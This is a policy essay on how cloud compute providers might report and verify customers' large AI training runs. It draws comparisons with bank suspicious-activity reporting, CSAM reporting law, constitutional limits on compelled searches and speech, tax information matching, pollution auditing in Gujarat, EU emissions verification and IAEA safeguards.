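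In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2020 proposal on cross-border transfers. Under existing rules, a bank that sends $3,000 or more must record who is sending and receiving the money and pass the details to the next institution. The proposal would have lowered the threshold to $250 for transfers into or out of the United States and made clear that the rules cover cryptocurrency. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) confirms that the threshold stays at $3,000. FinCEN said that the cryptocurrency industry had changed since 2020 and that it would want new public comment first, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026). Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, had objected that the lower threshold would expose people's everyday payments to surveillance. Banks would not have automatically sent the additional records to the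 government, but the privacy objection was much the same as for reporting.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), which would rewrite the requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Banking supervisors would have to notify and consult FinCEN about significant actions against a bank. This may reduce defensive reporting, because banks felt threatened by the number of agencies that could punish them, according to Takáts. The rule would take effect a year after FinCEN issued a final version, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

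The CTR threshold was still $10,000 in May 2026, although FinCEN had agreed with GAO's recommendation to reduce the number of unused reports.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Egan and Heim draw lessons from banking about penalties, structuring and shell companies, and they also take it as a model for international cooperation. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and names the countries that fall short. The Egmont Group connects national agencies like FinCEN so they can exchange intelligence.

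They do not expect compute providers to face the same costs. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but only a few customers of a few providers would exceed a threshold for the largest training runs. The technology newsletter Interconnected similarly contrasts more than 4,000 American banks with a handful of important cloud companies, and adds that these companies already meet strict compliance demands because banks are among their customers.

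But Interconnected doubts that the amount of computing is the right trigger, arguing that a regulator would want to know about a terrorist group or a blacklisted company no matter how small its workload. That is a good reason to check customers' names against sanctions lists, but those checks would not reveal that a respectable company had begun an unusually large training run.

Suspicion reports are harder to adapt to computing. Banks can learn from decades of prosecuted cases, and FinCEN regularly sends them descriptions of new laundering methods. Compute providers have few known cases of illicit training, and any method of classifying workloads will raise some false alarms. Accuracy makes a large difference in Takáts's model. If the bank's monitoring in the example were right only 60% of the time, it would flag 4,020 transfers, of which 60, or 1.5%, would be laundering, barely above the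 1% average for all transfers. Better-targeted investigations would then benefit society by about $16 per transfer, while monitoring and reporting would cost the bank about $50.

A compute provider also depends more on each customer than a bank does. A large bank can lose one suspicious trading company without noticing, but SpaceX receives a reported $1.25 billion a month from a single tenant, Anthropic, at Colossus 1. SpaceX would therefore have a strong reason not to treat Anthropic's conduct as suspicious. A report would also be hard to keep secret, because if an official asked Anthropic about its work there, Anthropic would have good reason to suspect that SpaceX had filed one.

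There is also less need to use suspicion to select what gets reported, because there are few customers. A bank has to choose which of its millions of accounts to report because nobody could read about all of them. Under the September 2024 draft on large training runs and clusters, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected reports from at most 15 companies. Officials could read every report from so few companies and call each one with questions, so a provider wouldn't need to decide which companies looked suspicious.

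## A duty to report without a duty to search

American banks must monitor accounts for suspicious activity and report it. Online companies must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they know about it, but they do not have to look for it. This duty applies to cloud companies, including firms such as Amazon that rent out computing power for AI.

### What the statute requires

The duty is in section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*. It begins when a company has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent offence. The company must then report "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established. NCMEC passes the reports to the police. If an offence seems to be only planned or imminent, reporting is optional.

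Under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a company to monitor its customers or their communications, or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences. A 1999 draft rule, described in the Federal Register (2003), had already specified that companies had no duty to monitor customers or content. Heim and colleagues are wrong about this American statute when they write that CSAM laws oblige compute providers to detect such content as well as report it.

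"Actual knowledge" is a much narrower trigger than the banks' "reason to suspect", and an online company that never looks has nothing to report.

The statute also gives the company "sole discretion" over what to put in the report. It lists useful details, such as the suspect's internet address, the time of the upload and the file itself, but requires none of them. The Commerce Department's January 2024 draft for cloud firms, by contrast, listed details that reports would have to include.

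Congress made the law stricter in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act.

| | Before May 2024 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for a first failure to report | $150,000 | $850,000, or $600,000 for companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users |
| Maximum fine for later failures | $300,000 | $1 million, or $850,000 for the smaller companies |
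| How long the company must preserve what it reported | 90 days | 1 year |
| What it must report | CSAM | CSAM, child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children |

The fines apply only to a company that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report. The section sets no penalty for a report that is useless or wrong.

### Millions of reports, many of little use

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies filed reports, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total. Many companies search voluntarily, and NCMEC gives 78 of them a list of hashes, short codes that let software recognize copies of known images.

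The REPORT Act appears to have changed what companies report, although it did not require them to search. In 2025, reports of online enticement rose 158% to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose 323%. NCMEC attributes part of the growth to the Act, though more crime may also have contributed.

More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 did not contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. Only 4% of the 111,000 reports from the dating app Grindr included a location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Over 90% of the reports from Elon Musk's X.AI were at first unusable. X.AI resubmitted them all with more detail after NCMEC raised the problem with X Corp., which runs the social network X.

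*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) examines why the police cannot act on many reports. The study drew on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. Many interviewees considered the CyberTipline enormously valuable, and it has led to rescues and prosecutions. But police struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person uploading one image, and only an investigation would reveal that one of those people was also abusing a child.

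The study found three main causes. Some companies would not spend engineers' time on filling in the form properly, or lost the staff who knew how. NCMEC had trouble keeping technical staff because technology companies paid more. Legal limits also prevented NCMEC from telling companies what to look for and sometimes from opening the files they sent.

Companies had also often deleted the evidence by the time police asked for it, because the law then required them to keep it for only 90 days. The study recommended at least 180 days and preferably a year. Congress adopted the one-year period a week later, when the House passed a bill the Senate had approved the previous December.

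### The surge in AI reports

Reports connected to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* uses this to explain why the New York Times was mistaken in July 2025 when it presented the half-year figures as a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

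Amazon had been scanning material from the public web before using it to train AI models. Its software compared the files with known CSAM and reported matches automatically. The CyberTipline form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked both for real images in training data and for AI-generated images. According to NCMEC, Amazon's reports did not include the files or even their hashes.

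Amazon filed about 1.1 million of these reports over the year, and the police could not act on any of them. The company said it lacked the necessary details about where the files came from and had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon had also deliberately set its software to flag doubtful matches, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

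Most of the matches were wrong. Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in April that its staff had since reviewed all 1,098,047 reports and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. It retracted the other 99.6%. Without the retracted reports, the CyberTipline's total for 2025 would have been about 20.2 million.

AI-related reports did still increase. NCMEC's breakdown of the reports from other sources adds up to more than 330,000, about five times the total for 2024. But only about 7,000 of them clearly described users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, and 133,000 did not explain how anyone had used AI.

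The law gave Amazon little reason to be careful, since it punishes deliberately failing to report but not filing a million mistaken reports. Banks file needless reports for a similar reason. Outside pressure helped. By August 2026, after Grassley's inquiry, Amazon had employees check each match before reporting it and included the web address where it found the file, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

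Amazon made these reports as a developer checking its own training data. Its cloud business filed far fewer, according to The Star. Amazon says that when hotlines such as NCMEC told it about suspected CSAM on a cloud customer's service, the customer resolved the problem without further intervention 91% of the time.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, and the police usually need a warrant to open someone's private files. The amendment does not restrict a company that searches on its own initiative. But a company that searches because the government requires it to may become the government's agent, and a court can then exclude what it found from a trial. A law that ordered companies to scan for CSAM could therefore make it harder to convict offenders.

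In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping and reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act. It held that a bank does not search its customers by keeping records of transactions it takes part in, even when the law requires those records. It also repeated that corporations do not have the same right to privacy as individuals. The Court did not decide whether cash reports violated the depositors' own rights, because the depositors in the case had not shown that they made any reportable transactions. Justices Powell and Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned that much broader reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

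Two years later the Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over a bank's records of their transactions. This helps explain why the government can make banks monitor accounts. The bank examines its own records, whereas an online company that scans private messages examines its customers' content.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned the rights of businesses themselves. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because hotels could not have a neutral official review a demand before they faced punishment. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records. By the same logic, the government could make compute providers keep usage logs, but would ordinarily have to let a provider contest an inspector's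 demand for the logs. A few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, lack this protection.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software recognized one of four images attached to an email, and AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent, and that its search had gone further than AOL's. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, NCMEC has since avoided telling companies what to look for because its instructions might turn the companies into government agents too. An AI regulator that told compute providers which signs of misuse to look for in customers' data would run the same risk.

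*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the government's access to records that companies hold. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that obtaining the records was a search, even though they belonged to the companies, because the records revealed a person's movements in detail and people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. The Court called its decision narrow and did not extend it to ordinary business records.

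*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies this case law to AI. The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a company becomes a government agent, so lower courts have devised their own. Some ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own interests. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, or whether the company cooperated with the government or performed a public function.

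Companies that scan for CSAM voluntarily usually pass these tests. One appeals court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), another held that Google was not a government agent when it compared hashes, because the law required it to report CSAM but not to search for it. Subsection (f) therefore protects prosecutors' evidence as well as users' privacy.

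Appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that only the company's software has examined. Lu points out that the same dispute could arise if a provider's software flagged a training run and officials examined the customer's data before any employee had reviewed it.

### Business records and customers' data

For computing, Lu distinguishes reporting objective measurements, which she expects courts to allow, from inspecting what customers store or run. The table combines her legal analysis with Heim and colleagues' account of what a provider can learn from the information it holds.

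| What the provider must report | What it has to examine | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's name, address and payments | Account records | Not a search |
| Chip-hours, dates and type of chip | Usage logs and bills | Not a search |
| Whether a job is training or inference | Technical data about how the hardware is running, most of which providers already have | Probably not a search |
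| The type of training data, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test | The customer's code or data | Probably a search if the law compels it |
| Whether a model could help with cyberattacks | The model or its data, and then a judgement about them | Probably a search if the law compels it, and possibly compelled speech |

The case for treating usage records as unprotected rests largely on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because callers give those numbers to the phone company, which records them for business purposes. Compute providers likewise log chip-hours to bill customers. The argument is weaker if a law makes a provider install new sensors to collect data it has no commercial use for, although *California Bankers* suggests the government can require some additional record keeping.

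Lu thinks the Commerce Department's January 2024 draft would not have turned providers into government agents, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them. That is right about the reporting clause, but the draft also required an annual certification. A provider with no tools for detecting such runs would have had to disclose that to its regulator, and this would have put it under some pressure to start looking.

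### The Fourth Amendment argument against compelled inspection

Lu argues that if a law made compute providers examine the content of models that customers train, a court might treat the providers as government agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise to limit their own access to customers' data, and there is no public sign that they examine such content now, so they could hardly claim to be acting for their own reasons. Lu considers the reply that a provider would only be enforcing its own terms of use, which already forbid various harmful activities. This is a good defence of a voluntary check, but it would probably fail if the court asked whether the government compelled the search.

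The argument also requires customers to have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares a company that encrypts its data and keeps the key to someone who locks a briefcase. She adds that the Supreme Court's decisions on mobile phones show that it is willing to give digital data stronger protection. Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that encryption is more like writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. The reply is that an outsider can learn a language or break a simple code, but cannot guess a modern encryption key. When Lu wrote, courts had not settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy for data in the cloud.

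Customers hand their data to the provider, and people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily reveal to a third party. Lu answers that this rule applies better to records about a communication, such as the number dialled, than to its contents. She would treat usage logs like the records and training data like the contents.

A customer might also have consented to a search by accepting the provider's terms of service. Some courts have accepted this argument in CSAM cases, while others have held that a company's right to look at an account does not end the user's right to privacy from the police. Lu doubts that the large cloud companies' terms amount to consent, because they leave customers in control of their data and do not announce any monitoring for law enforcement. Providers could rewrite their terms, but a customer that had to accept the new terms at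 every large provider might reasonably argue that its consent was not voluntary.

These steps make a strong case for an individual who keeps private files in the cloud, but a weaker one for an AI company. *Carpenter* protected a record of a man's daily movements, while an inspection of a training run would mostly reveal a company's product. Lu notes that training data can include people's medical or financial details. But those people are usually not the provider's customers, and courts generally let people object only to violations of their own Fourth Amendment rights. The company still has some protection, as the hotels did in *Patel*.

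Some foreign customers might have no Fourth Amendment claim. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A foreign company that rents servers in Virginia has a closer connection to the United States, but its claim is uncertain. The Commerce draft covered only foreign customers, so this argument could have been very important in a Fourth Amendment challenge.

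Even if compelled inspection is a search, it may still be lawful. Courts allow many regulatory inspections without a criminal warrant as long as the business can contest the demand before complying. Congress could include that right in a law on compute providers. Excluding the evidence from a criminal trial would also matter less to a regulator than to a prosecutor if the regulator only wanted to know about a training run, although a customer could ask a court to block the inspections themselves.

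### The First Amendment and compelled reports

Providers could bring a separate claim under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts usually require a law that compels speech to have a compelling reason and be narrowly tailored. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), they are more lenient when a business must disclose information that is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu expects reports of names, payments and chip-hours to pass this test, because providers already have the information and national security is a substantial reason to require it.

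A duty to report whether a model could be useful for cyberattacks is harder to defend. The provider would have to decide what counts as malicious and what the model can do, so Lu argues that the report would contain an opinion and the duty would face the stricter test. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in 2024, when it found the social network X likely to win its challenge to a California law requiring platforms to report how they define hate speech and misinformation.

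But banks have filed suspicion reports for decades, and these also require judgement. If requiring judgement were enough to make a compelled report unlawful, the bank rules would be in doubt too. The provider's reports are also confidential, so nobody would mistake them for its public views, whereas California meant to publish the platforms' reports. Lu's objection to capability reports is therefore plausible but far from certain to succeed.

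To inspect data that a customer has encrypted, a provider would have to write software that defeats its own protections, known as a backdoor. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and Lu argues that encryption also expresses the provider's public commitment to privacy, so an order to break it would force the provider to contradict itself. A court that accepted this argument would uphold the order only if it was narrowly tailored. Lu thinks a backdoor into every customer's data would fail that test, because few customers train dangerous models and those who do could add their own encryption or split up the work.

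Critics reply that software which unlocks a server performs a function and expresses nothing. The main precedents concerned academics who wanted to publish encryption code, which is very different from a tool that a cloud company uses internally. Apple raised the compelled-speech argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never decided the question. Lu's point about breadth is stronger than her claim about speech, since a backdoor would weaken security for every customer whether or not the code counts as expression. Providers might also have to redesign their confidential computing services, which keep data encrypted or isolated even during processing, before they could comply.

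Lu recommends limiting reports to usage and transaction data, and concedes that regulators would learn less as a result. They could tell from such a report that a customer had used enough computing power to train a very large model, but not whether the model was dangerous.

### The European dispute over scanning

In the European Union, companies need legal permission even to scan private messages voluntarily, because the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. A temporary exemption for CSAM lapsed after April 3, 2026, because the Parliament had voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue scanning anyway. In July,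 the EU restored the exemption until April 2028. Negotiations continue on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and which originally included scanning encrypted messages. Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content, but at the end of November they had not agreed whether companies may search for new images and grooming, or whether a judge must approve searches, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A duty to report chip-hours would avoid most of this conflict, because the provider would not have to read any messages. The General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to process personal data when a law requires it, and the usage records of a large training run mainly concern a business.

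## How reports are checked: tax matching, paid auditors and inspectors

After a provider reports a customer's chip-hours, the authority still has to check whether the figure is true. Authorities in other fields have worked on the same problem for decades. Tax agencies compare a person's return with what employers and banks have reported. Pollution regulators often rely on auditors that the polluter hires, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors.

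### Matching tax returns with other people's reports

Employers, banks and other businesses sent the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) almost 4.6 billion information returns in the 2024 fiscal year (IRS, 2025). An information return is a third-party report, such as an employer's statement of a worker's wages. Software compares it with the worker's tax return, and the IRS contacts the worker if the two disagree. If the worker filed nothing, the IRS can draw up a return from the third-party reports and charge the tax.

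In fiscal 2025 the IRS closed 987,460 cases in which the reports did not match and assessed $5.9 billion in additional tax, or about $6,000 a case. It closed another 592,773 cases in which the taxpayer had filed no return, worth nearly $2.9 billion, according to its *Compliance presence*. An authority that receives reports only from taxpayers could not have opened most of the cases in the second group, because it would not have known that a return was missing.

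People misreport much less of the income that somebody else also reports. The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) gives these rates, based on returns for 2014 to 2016:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Reported by a third party, which also withholds the tax (mainly wages) | 1% |
| Reported by a third party, with no tax withheld | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting (such as income from a small business) | 55% |

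The rates are net, so income that people overstated offsets income they left out. They do not prove that third-party reports make people more honest, since a builder who takes cash differs from a salaried nurse in other ways. The 55% is also partly a statistical estimate, because auditors never find all the hidden income and the agency adjusts for what they miss.

The figures are about ten years old. The IRS has since projected total unpaid tax up to 2022, but its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that most of these projections assume people's behaviour has not changed, so they are not new evidence that it has stayed the same. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson, the agency's former chief data and analytics officer, urged it to publish an update that had been due in autumn 2025.

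Denmark provides better evidence. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

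The auditors found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income that only they were responsible for reporting. Third parties report most Danish income, so people evaded tax on only about 2% of income overall. Being audited or receiving a letter led people to declare more self-reported income the next year. Neither had much effect on how much third-party-reported income they declared, because they were already declaring almost all of it.

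The experiment randomized audits and letters but not third-party reporting, so it shares some of the American data's weakness. But Kleven and colleagues also found that having income nobody else reported predicted evasion far better than age, sex or other personal characteristics did. Danes appear to pay tax on their wages mainly because they cannot hide them.

### How companies in Ecuador answered a mismatch

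A tax authority that finds a discrepancy may still collect no more tax. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines Ecuador's first large-scale use of third-party reports. The tax authority estimated each company's revenue from the purchases its customers reported, along with customs, bank and credit-card data. Because many customers filed no reports, the estimate was usually too low. Even so, 24% of the returns from about 88,500 companies declared less revenue than the estimate.

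In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 companies about discrepancies in their past returns and asked them to file corrected ones. Only 10–20% did. Some emails never reached the right person, but most companies did not respond, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them.

When the email stated the size of the discrepancy, companies that responded raised their declared revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of it. More than a third of those that filed a correction matched the authority's figure exactly. But companies also declared 96 cents more in costs for each dollar of revenue they added. Because tax is due on profit, the amount they owed barely changed.

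In the authority's sample letter, a company had declared revenue of $190,500, but third parties had reported $255,300, a discrepancy of $64,800. If the company followed the study's averages, it would add about $60,300 of revenue and $57,900 of costs, raising its profit by $2,400. Companies in Ecuador paid 15% of their profit to employees and 25% of the rest in tax, so the authority would collect about $510 in extra tax. If the company had added the revenue but no costs, the extra tax would have been about $12,800.

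Some of the new costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues argue that a company that hides revenue may also leave out genuine costs, because a small company with a plausible profit margin attracts less attention than a large one with a thin margin. But companies mostly put the new costs in categories that were hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs". Third-party reports covered some costs, but officials could use them only to confirm that a company had spent at least a certain amount. They would have needed an expensive audit to show that it had spent no more.

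The first round of emails mentioned a discrepancy without giving its size, and companies added only 36 cents of revenue per dollar of discrepancy. The rounds covered different tax years and companies, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized one. It suggests that many companies admitted only what they thought the authority could prove. An official who withholds the figure may get a smaller correction, but learns more about the company's honesty.

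### A provider's report as a check on the developer

An employer reports its workers' wages, and the tax agency, not the employer, verifies the workers' tax returns by comparing them with that report. A compute provider's report could likewise be a means of verification, without the provider checking anything itself, if an official compared it with the developer's own report of its training runs.

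With two reports to compare, a government can get some verification from a billing record. It would need to impose a much heavier duty if verification always required the provider to investigate its customers.

In the earlier example, a developer rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider would report 108 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed. If the developer had told the authority about a run of 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or had sent no notice, an official would know to ask why.

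The provider's invoice is a good source for this figure because the provider wants payment for every hour and the customer will dispute hours it did not use. Employers and workers also have opposing interests in how wages are reported, since an employer that understates them loses a tax deduction. But neither the provider nor the customer gains directly from giving the government the right number, so the report has to match the invoice, and officials should be able to ask for both.

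The developer could still explain the difference away. It might say that its chips had run at 25% of their peak speed, in which case 108 million chip-hours would yield 0.97 × 10²⁶ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. Invoices do not show how efficiently a customer used the chips. Or, like the companies in Ecuador, it could accept the provider's figure and adjust something that nobody else had reported, for example by saying that half the chip-hours had gone to answering users' requests. The training run would then fall to 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the two reports would agree. Officials would need evidence about the work the chips did to test that explanation.

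The match also depends on how many providers report. Like Ecuador's revenue estimates, a developer's total across several providers will be too low if one doesn't report because it is abroad or exempt. A low total can still show that a developer understated its use by more than the missing amount, but it can't show that a developer reported all its use.

Two parties can also agree to lie. Henrik Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argued in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016) that this is difficult in large firms, because a firm that keeps false accounts has to fool or satisfy many employees, any of whom could expose it. Large cloud companies also have many employees, but the argument is weaker if only a few people at the provider know what a secretive tenant has rented. If the provider and developer are in the same firm, they cannot supply two independent reports.

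Someone also has to compare the reports and follow up on the discrepancies. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks employers' tax returns against the wage statements they file for their workers. It found 137,272 discrepancies for 2013 but followed up only 17% of them, according to *Case Selection Processes Result in Billions of Dollars in Potential Employer Underreported* (2017), by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for taxes. The remaining cases involved more than $7 billion in possible unreported tax. About a fifth of them accounted for over $6.8 billion of that, so the IRS could have covered nearly all of it by choosing the largest cases, without taking on any more.

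TIGTA (2015) reported that software was finding discrepancies in more than 20 million individual tax returns a year. If that number has stayed about the same, the IRS now closes roughly one case for every 20 it finds. A computing regulator with reports from only 15 or so companies would not have too many cases to follow up, but it would need staff who understood the figures.

### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

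Outside auditors can examine what no second party has reported, such as a factory's emissions. Their weakness is that the company they examine usually hires them.

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to be audited every year. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to take measurements in three seasons of the year and send its findings to the state's pollution board. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

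A factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and the board considered the reports too unreliable to use against anyone.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years:

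- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Other factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

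Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges take unannounced readings at factories under the old rules. These differed most from the auditors' readings for particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a false figure would pass without looking suspiciously low.

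| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineering colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. They also reduced emissions, which were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules about six months after the last audit. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. About 10% of the factories in the sample had lost their electricity or water at least once in the year before the experiment, so an honest report could hurt a factory.

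In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at the others. The difference was therefore not just a result of the new rules attracting more honest auditors.

We can't tell which part of the reform had the most effect, because every treated factory got all of it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. With higher pay alone, a factory could still pay the auditor for a false reading, and repeat readings alone would do little to deter an auditor that gets its business by being lenient. They found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped separately.

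The reform did not get more factories to report. In both years, about 30% of the factories under the new rules submitted no audit, much the same as under the old rules. Some of these factories said they were exempt. Auditors also arranged their visits with factories in advance, so a factory could run its filters that day and turn them off afterwards.

### Verified emissions in Europe

The EU's emissions trading system makes power stations, factories and airlines surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Allowances cost money, so an operator gains by understating its emissions. According to the European Commission (2022), the checks are meant to ensure that operators report every tonne they emit.

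Under the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), an operator must first get the national authority to approve its monitoring plan, which fixes how it will measure its emissions. At the end of the year it writes a report, has an accredited verifier check it, and submits it by March 31. It then has until September 30 to surrender its allowances, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. If the verified report does not arrive, the authority estimates the emissions itself and deliberately sets the figure high enough to avoid understating them, so an operator has little to gain by not reporting.

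The operator normally chooses and pays its verifier, as factories did in Gujarat. Norway takes part in the system, and the Norwegian Environment Agency tells operators to select a verifier from a menu in the online registry. A national accreditation body supervises the verifiers and can withdraw their accreditation. Gujarat's auditors also faced disqualification, but the threat evidently did little to deter them. No one appears to have run a comparable experiment with random repeat measurements in Europe, so it is hard to say how much more accurate European reports are than Gujarat's.

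Carbon dioxide is easier to verify than smoke. An operator can usually calculate it from the fuel it burns:

emissions = fuel burned × carbon dioxide per unit of fuel × share of the fuel that burns completely

A verifier can compare the fuel figure with the supplier's invoices, which is another use of third-party reporting. The formula for a training run is similar, with chip-hours in place of fuel. The uncertain part is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. A computing regulator could follow the European approach and approve the calculation method before the run begins. The approved plan could also specify the numerical precision, which both American proposals for large clusters left open.

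An auditor for computing would examine a provider's usage logs, compare a sample with its invoices and count some of the chips. The auditor could catch a provider that had altered its totals or left out a customer, but could not find a data centre that nobody had told it about. To apply the Gujarat reform, the regulator would assign the auditor, pay it from a levy on all providers and have someone else repeat part of the audit.

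The repeat audit would be harder than in Gujarat, because a factory's chimney is usually still smoking ten days later, whereas a finished training run leaves only records. The second auditor would need some records that the provider could not have edited, such as the electricity company's meter readings. The run on 50,000 H100s would use 135 GWh, which is hard to hide in a utility's accounts.

Regulators would also have fewer auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year, but few firms could competently examine a cluster of 100,000 chips. With so few large providers, each client would also be worth a great deal to its auditor. These conditions make it more important to keep providers from choosing their auditors, but they also make random assignment less effective, because an auditor can expect to be assigned the same client again.

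### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges members without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make them. These checks are called safeguards. Under the standard agreement, which the agency's board approved in 1971, a state must declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. The IAEA then checks the declaration in a repeating cycle:

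1. The state supplies the design of each facility, and the agency divides it into zones whose operators measure everything that enters or leaves.
2. The operator keeps accounts for each zone. The state reports every change to the IAEA, and sends a full list after each stocktaking.
3. Inspectors compare the operator's accounts with the state's reports. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation and take samples for a laboratory.
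4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

The central calculation is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 102 kg at the end, 8 kg is missing. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses.

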